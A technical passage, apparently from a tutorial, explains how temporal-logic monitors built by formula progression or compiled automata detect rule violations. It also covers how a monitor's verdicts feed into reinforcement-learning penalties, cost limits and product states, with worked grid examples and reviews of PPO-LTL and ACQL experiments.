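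Sometimes this only causes a delay. No trace satisfies X *a* ∧ X ¬*a*, so even the empty prefix is bad. The first label turns the formula into *a* ∧ ¬*a*, which the simplifications above don't change. At the second label, one half becomes "false", so the monitor reports the violation two labels late. It would report it one label earlier if it recognised *a* ∧ ¬*a* as a contradiction. The same delay affects X *q* ∨ X ¬*q*, which becomes "true" only at the second label.

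In other cases the verdict never comes. No trace satisfies F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) either, but at each label *p* ∧ ¬*p* becomes "false" and the F rule adds the original formula back:

prog(F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*)) = false ∨ F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) = F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*)

No sequence of labels can satisfy F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*), but the monitor never reduces it to false. Each step produces false ∨ F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*), which simplifies to the original formula. Bacchus and Kabanza explain that progression checks formulas against particular states and does not prove theorems about all possible states. If G replaces F, the monitor reaches false after the first label, because false ∧ G (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) simplifies to false.

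Nobody would write F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) on purpose, but two reasonable-looking requirements can contradict each other in the same way. Suppose one person asks for disinfection before the first lab visit and another asks for a lab visit before the first disinfection:

(¬*lab* U (*disinfect* ∧ ¬*lab*)) ∧ (¬*disinfect* U (*lab* ∧ ¬*disinfect*))

No trace satisfies both halves. When the agent enters either square, one half becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation. But if the agent stays away from both squares, the formula never changes. A long training run could therefore produce only undecided episodes, and the designer might blame the learning algorithm.

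Bacchus and Kabanza also give an example in which a plan uses up a resource that it will need later. If a robot that can recharge only once wastes the charge and can no longer reach the goal, progression still leaves F *goal* unchanged for the rest of the episode. A planner considers only continuations that its actions can produce, so for the planner this is a missed dead end. For a monitor, "undecided" is the correct verdict, as it was for the agent trapped in a pit. To help the planner, Bacchus and Kabanza add a safety formula that forbids the conditions that make the goal unreachable.

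A theorem by Bauer and Falcone seems to contradict this. It states that if progression yields neither "true" nor "false", the correct verdict is "undecided". This is wrong for F (*p* ∧ ¬*p*) if the monitor only looks at how the formula is written. The theorem holds if "true" and "false" include every logically equivalent formula, but then the monitor needs a satisfiability check in addition to the rewriting rules.

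### Informative prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi's idea of an informative prefix lets us predict when progression will produce a result. Informally, such a prefix contains every fact needed to show that a formula is satisfied or violated, so there is no need to detect a hidden contradiction.

To define this for satisfaction, attach to each step of the prefix a set of formulas that have to hold from that step on. The prefix is informative if one can choose the sets so that:

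- the first set contains the original formula;
- every p or ¬p in a set is true of the label at that step;
- a set that contains a ∧ b also contains both a and b, and a set that contains a ∨ b also contains at least one of them;
- if a set contains X a, the next set contains a;
- if a set contains a U b, then either it also contains b, or it contains a and the next set contains a U b;
- if a set contains a R b, then it also contains b, and either it contains a or the next set contains a R b;
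- the set after the last label is empty.

The final condition ensures that nothing remains to be checked after the prefix. A prefix is informative about the violation of a formula if it is informative about the satisfaction of the formula's negation. For G ¬*red*, the negation is F *red*.

For φ = F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*) and the trace from the second example, these sets meet all the conditions:

| Step | Label | Set of formulas |
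|---|---|---|
| 1 | {coral} | φ |
| 2 | ∅ | φ |
| 3 | {coral} | φ, *coral* ∧ X *coral*, *coral*, X *coral* |
| 4 | {coral} | *coral* |
| after 4 | | none |

F a counts as true U a here, so φ can move on to the next set until the pair of *coral* labels begins. (The table leaves out the constant "true", which always holds.)

Some bad prefixes are not informative. Adapted to red squares, Kupferman and Vardi's example is

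G (¬*red* ∨ (X *q* ∧ X ¬*q*))

The part in the inner brackets can never hold, because X *q* and X ¬*q* contradict each other. The formula is therefore equivalent to G ¬*red*, and ∅ {red} is a bad prefix. But progression through {red} leaves *q* ∧ ¬*q* together with the original formula, and this becomes "false" only after the next label. If entering the red square ends the episode, there is no next label, and the monitor never reports the violation.

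Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas by how often this happens:

- An *intentionally safe* formula has only informative bad prefixes. G ¬*red* is an example.
- An *accidentally safe* formula has some bad prefixes that are not informative, but every trace that violates it eventually has an informative one. The formula with *q* above is an example.
- A *pathologically safe* formula has at least one violating trace with no informative prefix at all.

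They also prove that a safety formula in positive normal form is never pathological if its only temporal operators are X and R, with G as a special case of R. Such a formula is the negation of an scLTL formula. Every trace that satisfies an scLTL formula therefore has an informative prefix.

An alternating automaton, which can split into several copies while it reads a trace, connects informative prefixes to progression. In Kupferman and Vardi's construction, the states are the parts of the formula. For a conjunction, the automaton sends out a copy for each half and both must succeed, while for a disjunction one successful half is enough. These transition rules are the same as the rewriting rules for progression. Kupferman and Vardi show that the automaton accepts exactly the informative prefixes if every copy has to finish its checks within the prefix. Progression simplifies the formula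 to "true" at that same point. The only differences come from the constant "true" after an X. Progression turns X true into "true" at the first label, whereas the definition of an informative prefix requires a second label.

If a trace satisfies an scLTL formula, progression therefore turns the formula into "true" after finitely many labels. The inductive proof that such a formula has a good prefix also gives an upper limit on the number of labels needed. For F (*disinfect* ∧ X F *lab*) on the first grid episode, that limit was four. Progression leaves the formula unchanged at the first label. At the second, where the agent disinfects, it adds F *lab* as an alternative. The third label is empty and changes nothing, and the fourth, {lab}, makes the formula "true".

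Esparza and colleagues state that a trace satisfies a syntactically co-safe formula if and only if some prefix of the trace turns the formula into "true", and satisfies a syntactically safe formula if and only if no prefix turns the formula into "false".

### Why violation formulas are the safer choice

There is no such guarantee for scLTL formulas that a trace violates. The trace may have no bad prefix, as with F *goal*, or may have bad prefixes that progression never detects, as with the two contradictory lab requirements. How reliably a monitor reports a broken rule therefore depends on whether breaking the rule makes the formula true or false.

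| Encoding | When the agent breaks the rule | Does progression always report it? |
|---|---|---|
| scLTL violation formula, such as F *red* | the formula becomes true | yes, after finitely many labels |
| safety formula with only X, G and R, such as G ¬*red* | the formula becomes false | yes, after finitely many labels |
| scLTL formula for good behaviour, such as ¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*) | the formula becomes false | not in general |

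The first two rows describe the same monitor with the verdicts swapped, because prog(¬φ) = ¬prog(φ). A designer limited to scLTL therefore gets the full reporting guarantee for safety rules by writing formulas that describe their violations.

The formula in the third row happens to work well, and the first worked trace showed that it becomes "false" as soon as the agent enters a red square. But the designer has to check this for each formula of this kind, and it becomes harder when several formulas are combined. The lab requirements show the difference. As violation formulas for the two prohibitions, they become

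(¬*disinfect* U *lab*) ∨ (¬*lab* U *disinfect*)

This becomes true as soon as the agent enters either square, and an agent that avoids both breaks neither prohibition. The contradiction arose only because the positive versions also required the agent to visit both squares.

The monitor is guaranteed to report a violation after finitely many labels, but the episode may end before it does. With a redundant violation formula such as F (*red* ∧ (X *q* ∨ X ¬*q*)), the final verdict could be undecided even though the agent broke the rule at the last step. F *red* and F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*) don't have this problem, because all their good prefixes are informative. For these formulas, an undecided final verdict means that the agent did not break the rule at any step the monitor saw.

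## Choosing between progression and a compiled automaton

In the coral example, progression produced only three different formulas, no matter how long the trace was. A designer can therefore do all the rewriting in advance and store the results in a table, which is a DFA. Monitoring then takes one table lookup per step. But some short formulas need tables that are too large to build, and for those it is better to rewrite the formula during the episode.

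### Turning formulas into states

Compiling φ = F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*) starts with progressing φ through every possible label. The only thing that matters is whether the label contains *coral*. If it doesn't, the result is φ again. If it does, the result is *coral* ∨ φ, a new formula that gets its own row in the transition table. Progressing *coral* ∨ φ gives "true" if the label contains *coral* and φ if it doesn't. Progressing "true" always gives "true", so there are no more new formulas and the table is complete.

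| State | Remaining formula | Next state with *coral* | Next state without *coral* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | φ | B | A |
| B | *coral* ∨ φ | C | A |
| C (rule broken) | true | C | C |

The monitor starts in A and looks up one row per label, so it reports a violation at the same label as progression.

The procedure works for any scLTL formula, but only if the program notices when two results amount to the same thing. Let ψ be (F *a*) U (F *b*). One empty label turns it into F *b* ∨ (F *a* ∧ ψ), and a second gives

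F *b* ∨ (F *a* ∧ (F *b* ∨ (F *a* ∧ ψ)))

Each additional empty label adds another layer, so a program that compares formulas symbol by symbol never finishes. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) show the same growth in a formula with "always". They use the standard remedy, propositional equivalence, which treats each temporal part as a Boolean variable. With x for F *a*, y for F *b* and z for ψ, the two results become y ∨ (x ∧ z) and y ∨ (x ∧ (y ∨ (x ∧ z))). These have the same truth table, so the program treats them as one state.

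Merging propositionally equivalent formulas into one state keeps the number of states finite. As *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) explains, progression never creates new temporal subformulas, so every remaining formula is a Boolean combination of n parts of the original. There are only 2^(2ⁿ) different Boolean functions of n variables.

Propositional equivalence can still leave duplicate states, because it doesn't account for the meaning of the temporal operators. Minimisation starts with "true" in one group and all other states in another, then splits a group whenever two of its states move to different groups on the same label. States that are still together at the end behave identically and are merged. Duret-Lutz and colleagues included their translation in Spot 2.15. On 494 formulas from the literature, minimising the automata barely increased the running time.

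Compiling also supplies the verdicts that plain progression misses. A graph search of the finite table finds every state from which no path leads to "true", and the monitor can report "violated" as soon as it enters one. The two contradictory lab requirements compile to two states, "false" and the starting formula, which an empty label leaves unchanged. Neither leads to "true", so the search shows before training that no agent can satisfy both requirements. If every path from a state must eventually reach "true", the monitor can report "satisfied" there.

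### How large the table gets

The formula F (*a* ∧ X … X *b*), with k X operators, becomes true when *b* holds exactly k steps after *a*. For k = 10, the monitor has to record whether *a* held at each of the last ten steps, because *b* could still hold ten steps after any of them. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, plus the state "true", for a total of 1,025 states, or 2ᵏ + 1 in general. Minimisation can't reduce this number, because if two records differ at some step, a continuation whose only *b* comes ten steps after that step makes the formula true for one record and not for the other.

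Progression handles this formula easily because it stores only the current record. The remaining formula is the original plus at most ten alternatives from the list *b*, X *b*, X X *b* and so on, one for each recent step with *a*. The full table also contains records that the agent may never produce. For example, if *a* never occurs twice within ten steps, the monitor visits at most 12 of the 1,025 states.

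Changing "exactly ten steps later" to "within ten steps" gives the formula F (*a* ∧ X (*b* ∨ X (*b* ∨ …))), with ten *b*s, and shrinks the table to 12 states because only the most recent *a* matters. However, propositional equivalence alone would produce 514 states, since it treats X *b* and X (*b* ∨ X *b*) as unrelated variables. Duret-Lutz and colleagues avoid this kind of duplication by also distributing X over ∧ and ∨, so that X (*b* ∨ X *b*) becomes X *b* ∨ X X *b*.

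In the worst case, the number of monitor states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In a simplified version of an example from Kupferman and Vardi, the agent produces blocks of n bits until a signal appears, and the formula becomes true if the block after the signal repeats an earlier one. Before the signal, the monitor has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks have occurred, so it must distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) sets of blocks. There are 256 sets for 3-bit blocks and more than 4 billion for 5-bit blocks, while the length of the scLTL formula grows only with the square of n.

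Progression can still require exponential memory, because identifying one of 2^(2ⁿ) sets takes 2ⁿ bits. Roşu and Havelund, in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, show that a suitably simplified remaining formula is at most exponentially larger than the original, and that some formulas do grow this much. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, give a similar memory bound, of order m² · 2ᵐ · log m, for their own rule-based monitor on a formula of size m. Neither bound depends on episode length.

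Without simplification there is no such limit. A single progression step can double the formula's size, so Winkler and colleagues bound the size after t labels by |φ| · 2ᵗ, where |φ| is the size of the original formula. A formula of size 10 could in principle grow to about 10 million after 20 labels.

A designer who can accept some late reports can use a smaller automaton. Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, prove that exponentially many states are enough to detect at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though not necessarily the earliest. Their automaton is nondeterministic, so one label can lead to several next states, and the monitor has to track a set of current states, using one bit per automaton state. Listing all these sets in a table would make its size doubly exponential again.

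### Progression and automata on 8,108 traces

Winkler and colleagues compared the two approaches experimentally in 2026. They used LTLf and the four-valued verdicts, which require more than rewriting. After each label, their progression monitor first determines whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. A satisfiability solver then checks whether some continuation could change the answer:

- If the formula is currently satisfied, the solver looks for a continuation that violates it.
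- If the formula is currently violated, the solver looks for a continuation that satisfies it.

No check is needed after a safety formula is violated or a co-safety formula is satisfied, because both outcomes are final.

An scLTL monitor therefore needs at most one check, which tests whether the formula can still become true. For a violation formula such as F *red*, the check only shows whether the agent can still break the rule, so a designer can omit it without missing any violations. For an scLTL formula that describes good behaviour, the check finds the violations that plain progression misses.

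The comparison used two sets of problems, with a limit of 180 seconds for each pair of a formula and a trace. The first set contained 1,744 formulas from a 2025 competition for programs that build controllers from temporal specifications. Each formula was paired with up to three traces of 500 labels each, which gave 4,471 pairs. Generating one kind of trace required a DFA, so formulas whose DFA could not be built contributed fewer pairs, which slightly favours the automata.

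The second set came from business processes. The researchers used software to extract rules such as "whenever *a* happens, *b* follows later" from public event logs. They joined the rules for each log into one large formula and checked it against traces from the same log. This gave 3,637 pairs of formulas and traces, with an average trace length of 18 labels.

They built the DFAs with two programs, Lydia and Spot. They also tested a combination that starts with progression while Spot builds the DFA in parallel, and switches to the DFA when it is ready. The results on the business-process set were:

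| Monitor | Pairs finished, out of 3,637 | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA from Lydia | 2,621 | 0.09 s | 0.80 s |
| DFA from Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s | 2.11 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s | 2.71 s |
| Combination | 3,577 | 0.11 s | 4.42 s |

The average times include only finished pairs, so methods that finished more of the hard pairs tend to have higher averages. On pairs that both approaches finished, the DFA monitor was about twice as fast as progression. Its timeouts almost always came during construction of the automaton, before it had read any of the trace.

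On the competition set, progression finished 3,710 pairs and the Lydia monitor at least 3,495. Only 2,744 of these pairs were the same, so each method finished hundreds that the other did not. Across both sets, progression finished 18% more pairs than the DFA monitors, and the combination finished about 30% more.

Much of the difference comes from formula size, as progression did better on formulas with a size above about 1,000 or with more than about 80 propositions. Progression's own failures had a different cause. Whenever it timed out and the DFA monitor didn't, the correct verdict at the end was "satisfied" or "violated" rather than a provisional one. To reach either verdict, the solver has to prove that no continuation could change the answer, which is harder for it than finding one that does.

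### One rule and millions of training steps

None of these experiments involved a learning agent, and training favours automata more than they did. In the experiment, each run built a DFA, which usually took more than 90% of the total time, and then used it on a single trace. A training run uses the same DFA for every episode. If construction takes 180 seconds and training lasts 10 million steps, construction adds an average of 18 microseconds per step. Winkler and colleagues also note that a longer construction may be worthwhile when many traces share one specification.

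The formulas were also much larger than typical safety rules, with an average size of about 5,000 in the competition set and 2,000 in the business-process set. The coral formula has only a few symbols, and compiling is the obvious choice for a short, fixed rule like this one.

Progression would probably be faster with scLTL than in these measurements. Satisfiability checks took 62% of the measured time on average, and a monitor for a violation formula doesn't need them. Progression also remains useful when the rule changes from one episode to the next, because each new DFA might be used for only a few hundred steps.

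If the full table would be too large, the designer can build it as training proceeds. The program looks up the current formula and label in a cache, and if the pair is missing, it progresses the formula and saves the result. Roşu and Havelund found that caching rewrites made their monitor almost ten times faster. Winkler and colleagues, whose program cached only within a single trace, suggest keeping the cache across traces and point out that this amounts to building a DFA lazily.

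This approach suits learning agents because they visit the same situations repeatedly. The cache soon holds most of the states and labels that occur in practice, and the program never spends time on combinations that the environment can't produce. However, the program can't prove that a formula is contradictory this way, because that requires examining every possible label.

### Checking a finished episode backwards

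If a verdict is needed only after the episode, the program needs neither progression nor an automaton. Roşu and Havelund describe a method that reads the trace from the last label to the first. At each step, it works out whether each subformula is true, using only the current label and the results for the following step. For example, F *a* is true now if *a* is true now or F *a* is true at the next step.

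For the coral formula and the trace {coral} ∅ {coral} {coral}, the calculation runs from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Step | Label | *coral* | X *coral* | *coral* ∧ X *coral* | F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {coral} | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | {coral} | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | ∅ | false | true | false | true |
| 1 | {coral} | true | false | false | true |

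The last entry in the bottom row is the verdict on the whole episode: the robot broke the rule.

The running time is proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the size of the formula. An episode of 500 labels with the four subformulas here requires 2,000 entries. The program stores only the current row and the previous one, which together take two bits per subformula. The formula with ten X operators, whose DFA has 1,025 states, needs 28 bits. A forward monitor has to account for every possible continuation of the trace, but this method works backwards, so it has already evaluated the later labels when it reaches each position.

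Applying the operators' definitions recursively, without saving intermediate answers, is far slower. When Roşu and Havelund tried this on a traffic-light formula, one check took about 1,000 seconds for a trace of 1,000 events. With 10,000 events, it had not finished after more than ten hours.

The backward method also finds every violation of the rule, including the overlapping pairs of *coral* labels that a progression monitor misses when it resets after each report.

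Roşu and Havelund treat the last label as if it repeated forever, which would make X *coral* true at step 4. The program should instead set every X formula to false at the last step, as in the table, so that it gives the same result as an online monitor for episodes that end in the reef.

The main disadvantage is delay. The program has to store the whole trace, and it finds violations too late to stop the agent. The method is therefore suitable for evaluating saved episodes, but not for intervening during one.

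### Simplification, caching and several rules

A progression monitor should simplify the formula after every step. Removing "true" and "false" is not enough to stop the formula growing. If *a* holds at every step, for instance, F (*a* ∧ F *b*) gains another copy of F *b* each time until *b* occurs. Deleting repeated terms fixes this case, but (F *a*) U (F *b*) also needs the rule that y ∨ (x ∧ y) equals y. Storing each formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time, is more reliable. With a fixed order of variables, equivalent Boolean formulas always produce the same diagram, so the monitor can recognise a state it has seen before.

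The cache should ignore propositions that the formula doesn't mention. With 20 propositions there are more than a million possible labels, but the coral rule needs only two entries per state. For formulas with many propositions, Duret-Lutz and colleagues store each state's transitions as a decision diagram whose endpoints are the next states, and share any identical parts between states. Roşu and Havelund also order the tests so that the monitor evaluates as few propositions as possible. This helps when a proposition is slow to evaluate, such as one that checks whether a long list is sorted.

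At the start of each episode, the program should restore the original formula but keep the cache. The cached results depend only on the formula and the label, so they remain correct in every episode.

When there are several rules, it is usually best to give each its own monitor. Suppose three violation formulas use different propositions and compile to 3, 12 and 1,025 states. Separate tables have 1,040 states in total, while a single table for the three formulas joined with ∨ has 22,529, because it needs a state for almost every combination of their states. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) likewise splits a specification into its conjuncts, whose smaller DFAs are quick to build.

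Separate monitors also show which rule the agent broke, and the others can keep running after one reports a violation. A single DFA for all the rules normally gives only the combined verdict. Winkler and colleagues note that progression can report on each part of a conjunction separately, which they see as an advantage for specifications with many small rules.

However, separate monitors can't detect a conflict between rules that are each satisfiable alone, such as the two lab requirements. When rules describe good behaviour, the designer should compile their conjunction once before training to check that "true" is reachable, then monitor the rules separately.

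## Connecting the monitor to the learning algorithm

A monitor that only reports violations doesn't change what an agent learns. The designer also has to give the agent the monitor's current state as an input and give each violation a consequence that the learning algorithm can detect.

### Why the current square is not enough

An agent starts in the middle of a three-square corridor, with a disinfection station at the left end and a lab at the right. It should reach the lab while obeying the rule ¬*lab* U *disinfect*. The correct plan takes three steps: left to the station, back to the middle, and right into the lab.

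This plan needs two different actions in the middle square, but a policy that sees only the current square can't tell when to take each one. An agent that always goes left from the middle walks back and forth forever, and one that always goes right breaks the rule on its first move. If the agent instead goes right with probability p, lowering p makes it safer but slower, because it breaks the rule with probability p and otherwise needs 2/p + 1 steps on average.

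| Policy in the middle square | Chance of breaking the rule | Average steps to the lab if the rule is kept |
|---|---|---|
| right with probability 0.1 | 10% | 21 |
| right with probability 0.01 | 1% | 201 |
| left before disinfecting, right afterwards | 0% | 3 |

Standard algorithms such as Q-learning assume the Markov property, that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A reward for following the lab rule breaks this assumption, because moving from the middle into the lab violates the rule only if the agent has not disinfected first.

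### The product state

The remedy is to let the agent observe the product state (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the monitor's. For this rule, q can be the original formula φ, "true" or "false". The agent can now learn to go left in (middle, φ) and right in (middle, true).

If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the product moves as follows:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

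Here δ is the monitor's transition table. If the monitor uses progression instead of a table, δ(q, σ) is prog(q, σ). The environment behaves as before, and the monitor's state updates deterministically. The episode starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), so the monitor has already read the first label when the agent chooses its first action.

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, proved that if the reward depends only on the verdict, the best policy based on the pair earns the same expected discounted return as the best policy based on the full history. A neural network could in principle learn to remember the relevant events by itself, but their experiments suggest that this is much harder. On tasks that required avoiding certain squares, a recurrent network that received the progressed formula earned an average reward of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for one that received only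 the original formula.

The product can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of monitor states, but the program keeps only the current pair and never has to list them all. If there are several monitors, the agent needs the state of each one.

Published definitions differ on which label the monitor reads, and the choice can hide violations. Vaezipoor and colleagues label the state the agent is leaving together with the action it takes there. If the label depends only on the state and entering a red square ends the episode, the monitor never reads that square's label, because the agent takes no action there. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) labels the new state but starts the automaton without reading the first label, so if an agent starts in the disinfection station, the automaton does not record the visit. The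 product rule above, with its starting pair, avoids both problems.

### Act, label, progress, reward

The training loop extends the monitoring loop by a few lines. Here the monitor uses a violation formula and the response is a penalty of 40:

```
s ← the start state
q ← simplify(prog(violation formula, L(s)))

repeat until the episode is over:
    choose action a from (s, q)
    take action a and receive s′ and reward r
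    q′ ← simplify(prog(q, L(s′)))
    if q′ is "true" and q was not:
        r ← r − 40
    store (s, q), a, r, (s′, q′) for learning
    s ← s′ and q ← q′
```

If the program calculates the reward before it progresses the formula, the penalty arrives one step late. The learner then assigns the penalty to the action after the violation, or never receives it because the episode has ended. Storing the old q with the new s′ is another easy mistake. In the corridor, the learner would treat an agent that has just reached the station as if it still had to disinfect.

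### Choosing a response to a violation

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and another 60 for fetching a sample from the lab. The agent must disinfect before entering the lab, but the disinfection station is out of order, so it can fetch the sample only by breaking this rule. The violation formula is ¬*disinfect* U *lab*, which becomes true when the agent enters the lab without disinfecting first.

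With a one-off penalty of 40, an agent that breaks the rule earns 100 + 60 − 40 = 120, while one that keeps it earns 100. The penalty therefore fails to deter the violation, and more training only makes the agent better at fetching the sample. Any penalty above 60 would work in this example.

The required penalty grows if the violation is uncertain or delayed. If a shortcut gains 60 and breaks the rule one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 600. If the violation is certain but comes 50 steps after the gain, and the learner discounts rewards by 0.99 per step, the penalty has to exceed 99. A penalty works with any learning algorithm, but the designer has to know how much the agent could gain from a violation.

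Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, calculated a weight that is always large enough. They add λ times a score for satisfying an LTL formula to the ordinary reward. Suppose the ordinary reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, the discount factor is γ, and every policy without the best possible score falls short of it by at least ε. Then the best policy for the combined reward also has the best possible score if

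λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must exceed 10,000. In practice ε is usually unknown, so the paper treats λ as a setting to tune. The theorem also covers only the best policy, which training may not find. In one of the paper's environments, the agent had to keep visiting three coloured regions while avoiding a fourth. Trained on the combined reward, it collected the ordinary reward nearby and ignored the formula, which gave no reward until the agent had completed a full round of the three regions.

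If the episode ends as soon as the agent enters the lab, the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. An agent that goes to the lab first gets at most 60 instead of 100, so it earns more by following the rule. But if reaching the goal doesn't end the episode, the agent can collect the 100 first and then fetch the sample, when it has no more reward to lose.

Ending the episode at a violation can encourage violations if every step carries a negative reward. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with orange, blue and yellow flags, where touching the yellow flag too early fails the task. One of its reward functions penalizes every step without progress. Going straight to the yellow flag ends the episode after five steps with a return of −0.69. Completing the task takes 20 steps and gives −1.33, so the agent gets a higher return by failing quickly.

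**A cost with a limit.** The designer can keep violations out of the reward and count them as a separate cost, with a limit d on the average cost per episode. If each episode costs 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, d is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ after each round of training:

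λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − d))

In the lab example, let λ start at 40, with α = 10 and d = 0.05. The agent breaks the rule in every episode, so λ rises by 9.5 per update, to 49.5, 59 and then 68.5. Since λ now exceeds the sample's value of 60, the agent stops fetching the sample. The designer does not need to know that value in advance.

However, the average cost is now below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per update. When λ drops below 60, the agent starts breaking the rule again and λ jumps back up. If the agent adapts fully between updates, it breaks the rule in one round out of 20. This averages exactly 5%, but training could stop on a policy that breaks the rule every time. Real policies change more gradually, but the designer should still test the final policy instead of relying on the training average.

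A shield blocks an action before it causes a violation and substitutes another. This can prevent violations even during training, whereas an agent that learns from a penalty or a cost has to break the rule first. But the shield has to predict which labels an action will lead to, and there has to be a safe alternative.

### A violated formula stays violated

Because a final verdict never changes, the monitor reports at most one violation per episode. A one-off penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid further violations after the first. Suppose each red square contains an item worth 15 and the penalty for breaking "never red" is 40. Visiting one red square gives the agent a net reward of −25, but visiting four gives it 60 − 40 = 20.

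One option is to end the episode at the first violation. Another is to penalize the agent for every step after the violation, but then the total penalty depends on how many steps remain. With a penalty of 1 per step in a 500-step episode, a violation at step 10 leads to a total penalty of 490, while one at step 490 leads to a total of 10.

The designer can also reset the monitor by restoring the original formula after each report. Under F *red*, the penalties for the four squares then total 160, which is more than the 60 in reward that the squares give. The program should store the restored formula as q′, because the agent's next action depends on it.

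Resetting also changes what a cost limit means. Without resets, a limit of 0.05 allows a violation in up to 5% of episodes. With resets, it limits the average number of violations per episode, so the agent could commit five violations in 1% of episodes or one violation in 5% of episodes.

With ¬*disinfect* U *lab*, a reset monitor reports a new violation at every step the agent spends in the lab. To penalize the agent only once per visit, the program must restore the formula only after the agent leaves. This adds a "waiting" state to the monitor, which the agent also needs to see.

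The program should reset only after a violation. A loop that also restarted this formula when it became "false" would lose the record that the agent had disinfected and report the next visit to the lab as a violation.

### Cost limits in practice: PPO-LTL

PPO-LTL, a 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, combines automaton monitors with cost limits. It learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Its rules can use all of LTL, not just scLTL. An ordinary reward describes most of the task, and the formulas mainly state constraints, although a formula can also require a goal and add costs until the agent reaches it.

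PPO-LTL compiles each rule into an automaton for infinite traces. When a monitor detects a violation, it emits a cost with a weight chosen for that rule. The system estimates how much better or worse each action is than average, separately for reward and for cost. It then scales the cost estimates by their multipliers and subtracts them from the reward estimate.

The researchers tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rules about collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings, among others. They trained each method for 100,000 steps with three random seeds. The cost limit was 0.02 in a strict version and 0.1 in a relaxed one.

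| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Average cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 | not measured |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.25 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.08 |

The strict version's collision rate was 45% lower than plain PPO's, but with three seeds and such large spreads, the difference could be partly luck. The same results list an average of 154 collisions for the strict version and 8 for plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the collision rates. A version trained without the collision rule had a collision rate of 0.159, so it isn't clear that this rule caused the improvement.

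The strict version also ended training with an average cost more than ten times its limit. A cost limit takes effect only as its multiplier grows, and 100,000 steps were apparently too few for the multiplier to grow enough, since it had only reached 0.03. Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm settles near a stationary point, where small changes no longer help much, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

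In the other environment, ZonesEnv, a simulated robot moves between coloured zones. The two PPO-LTL agents hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, slightly more than plain PPO's 3.7%. Wall hits are weak evidence of whether an agent followed the temporal rules, and the comparison doesn't include how often each agent broke those rules. Monitoring added little training time. PPO-LTL took 235 seconds for 200,000 steps, and plain PPO took 226 seconds.

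### Learning which actions are safe

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL; Manganaris et al., 2025) takes a formula that states both the task and the constraint, such as F *g* ∧ G ¬*o* for "reach *g* and never enter *o*". Formulas are written in signal temporal logic, which extends LTL by also giving each proposition a numerical value, such as the distance to an obstacle. ACQL accepts those that translate into a deterministic Büchi automaton, a type of automaton for infinite traces.

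ACQL uses the automaton to separate the constraint from the task. The agent has failed once the automaton enters a state with no path to an accepting state. In every other state, the agent must avoid the labels that lead directly to failure, and the labels on the remaining transitions become its subgoals. In the scLTL formula ¬*red* U *goal*, for example, *red* is the label to avoid and *goal* is the subgoal.

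ACQL then learns two functions. One estimates the future reward of each action, and the other estimates the lowest safety value that will occur from now on, which is negative if the agent will ever break the constraint. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive safety estimate.

The minimum suits rules whose violations can't be repaired. If the safety values along an episode are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, their sum is positive, but their minimum is negative, which correctly shows a violation. Manganaris and colleagues also argue that the minimum is easier to learn than a sum of future costs, because the agent only has to predict whether a violation will happen, not how many there will be or when. When they replaced the minimum with a discounted sum of costs, the success rate on tasks with constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

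They compared ACQL with a method that ends the episode after a violation and one that deducts 1,000 for every unsafe step. These are the success rates for F *g* ∧ G ¬*o* after five million training steps, averaged over five seeds:

| Simulated robot | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

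The results for the penalty are more informative. The penalty method succeeded in over 90% of episodes when the robots had to visit two goals in order without an obstacle, so the constraint seems to have caused its failures. The method that ended episodes almost never reached the two goals even without an obstacle, so its failures don't show that ending episodes is a bad response. ACQL also had an advantage unrelated to safety. It learns from failed attempts by treating the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Without this technique, ACQL's average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

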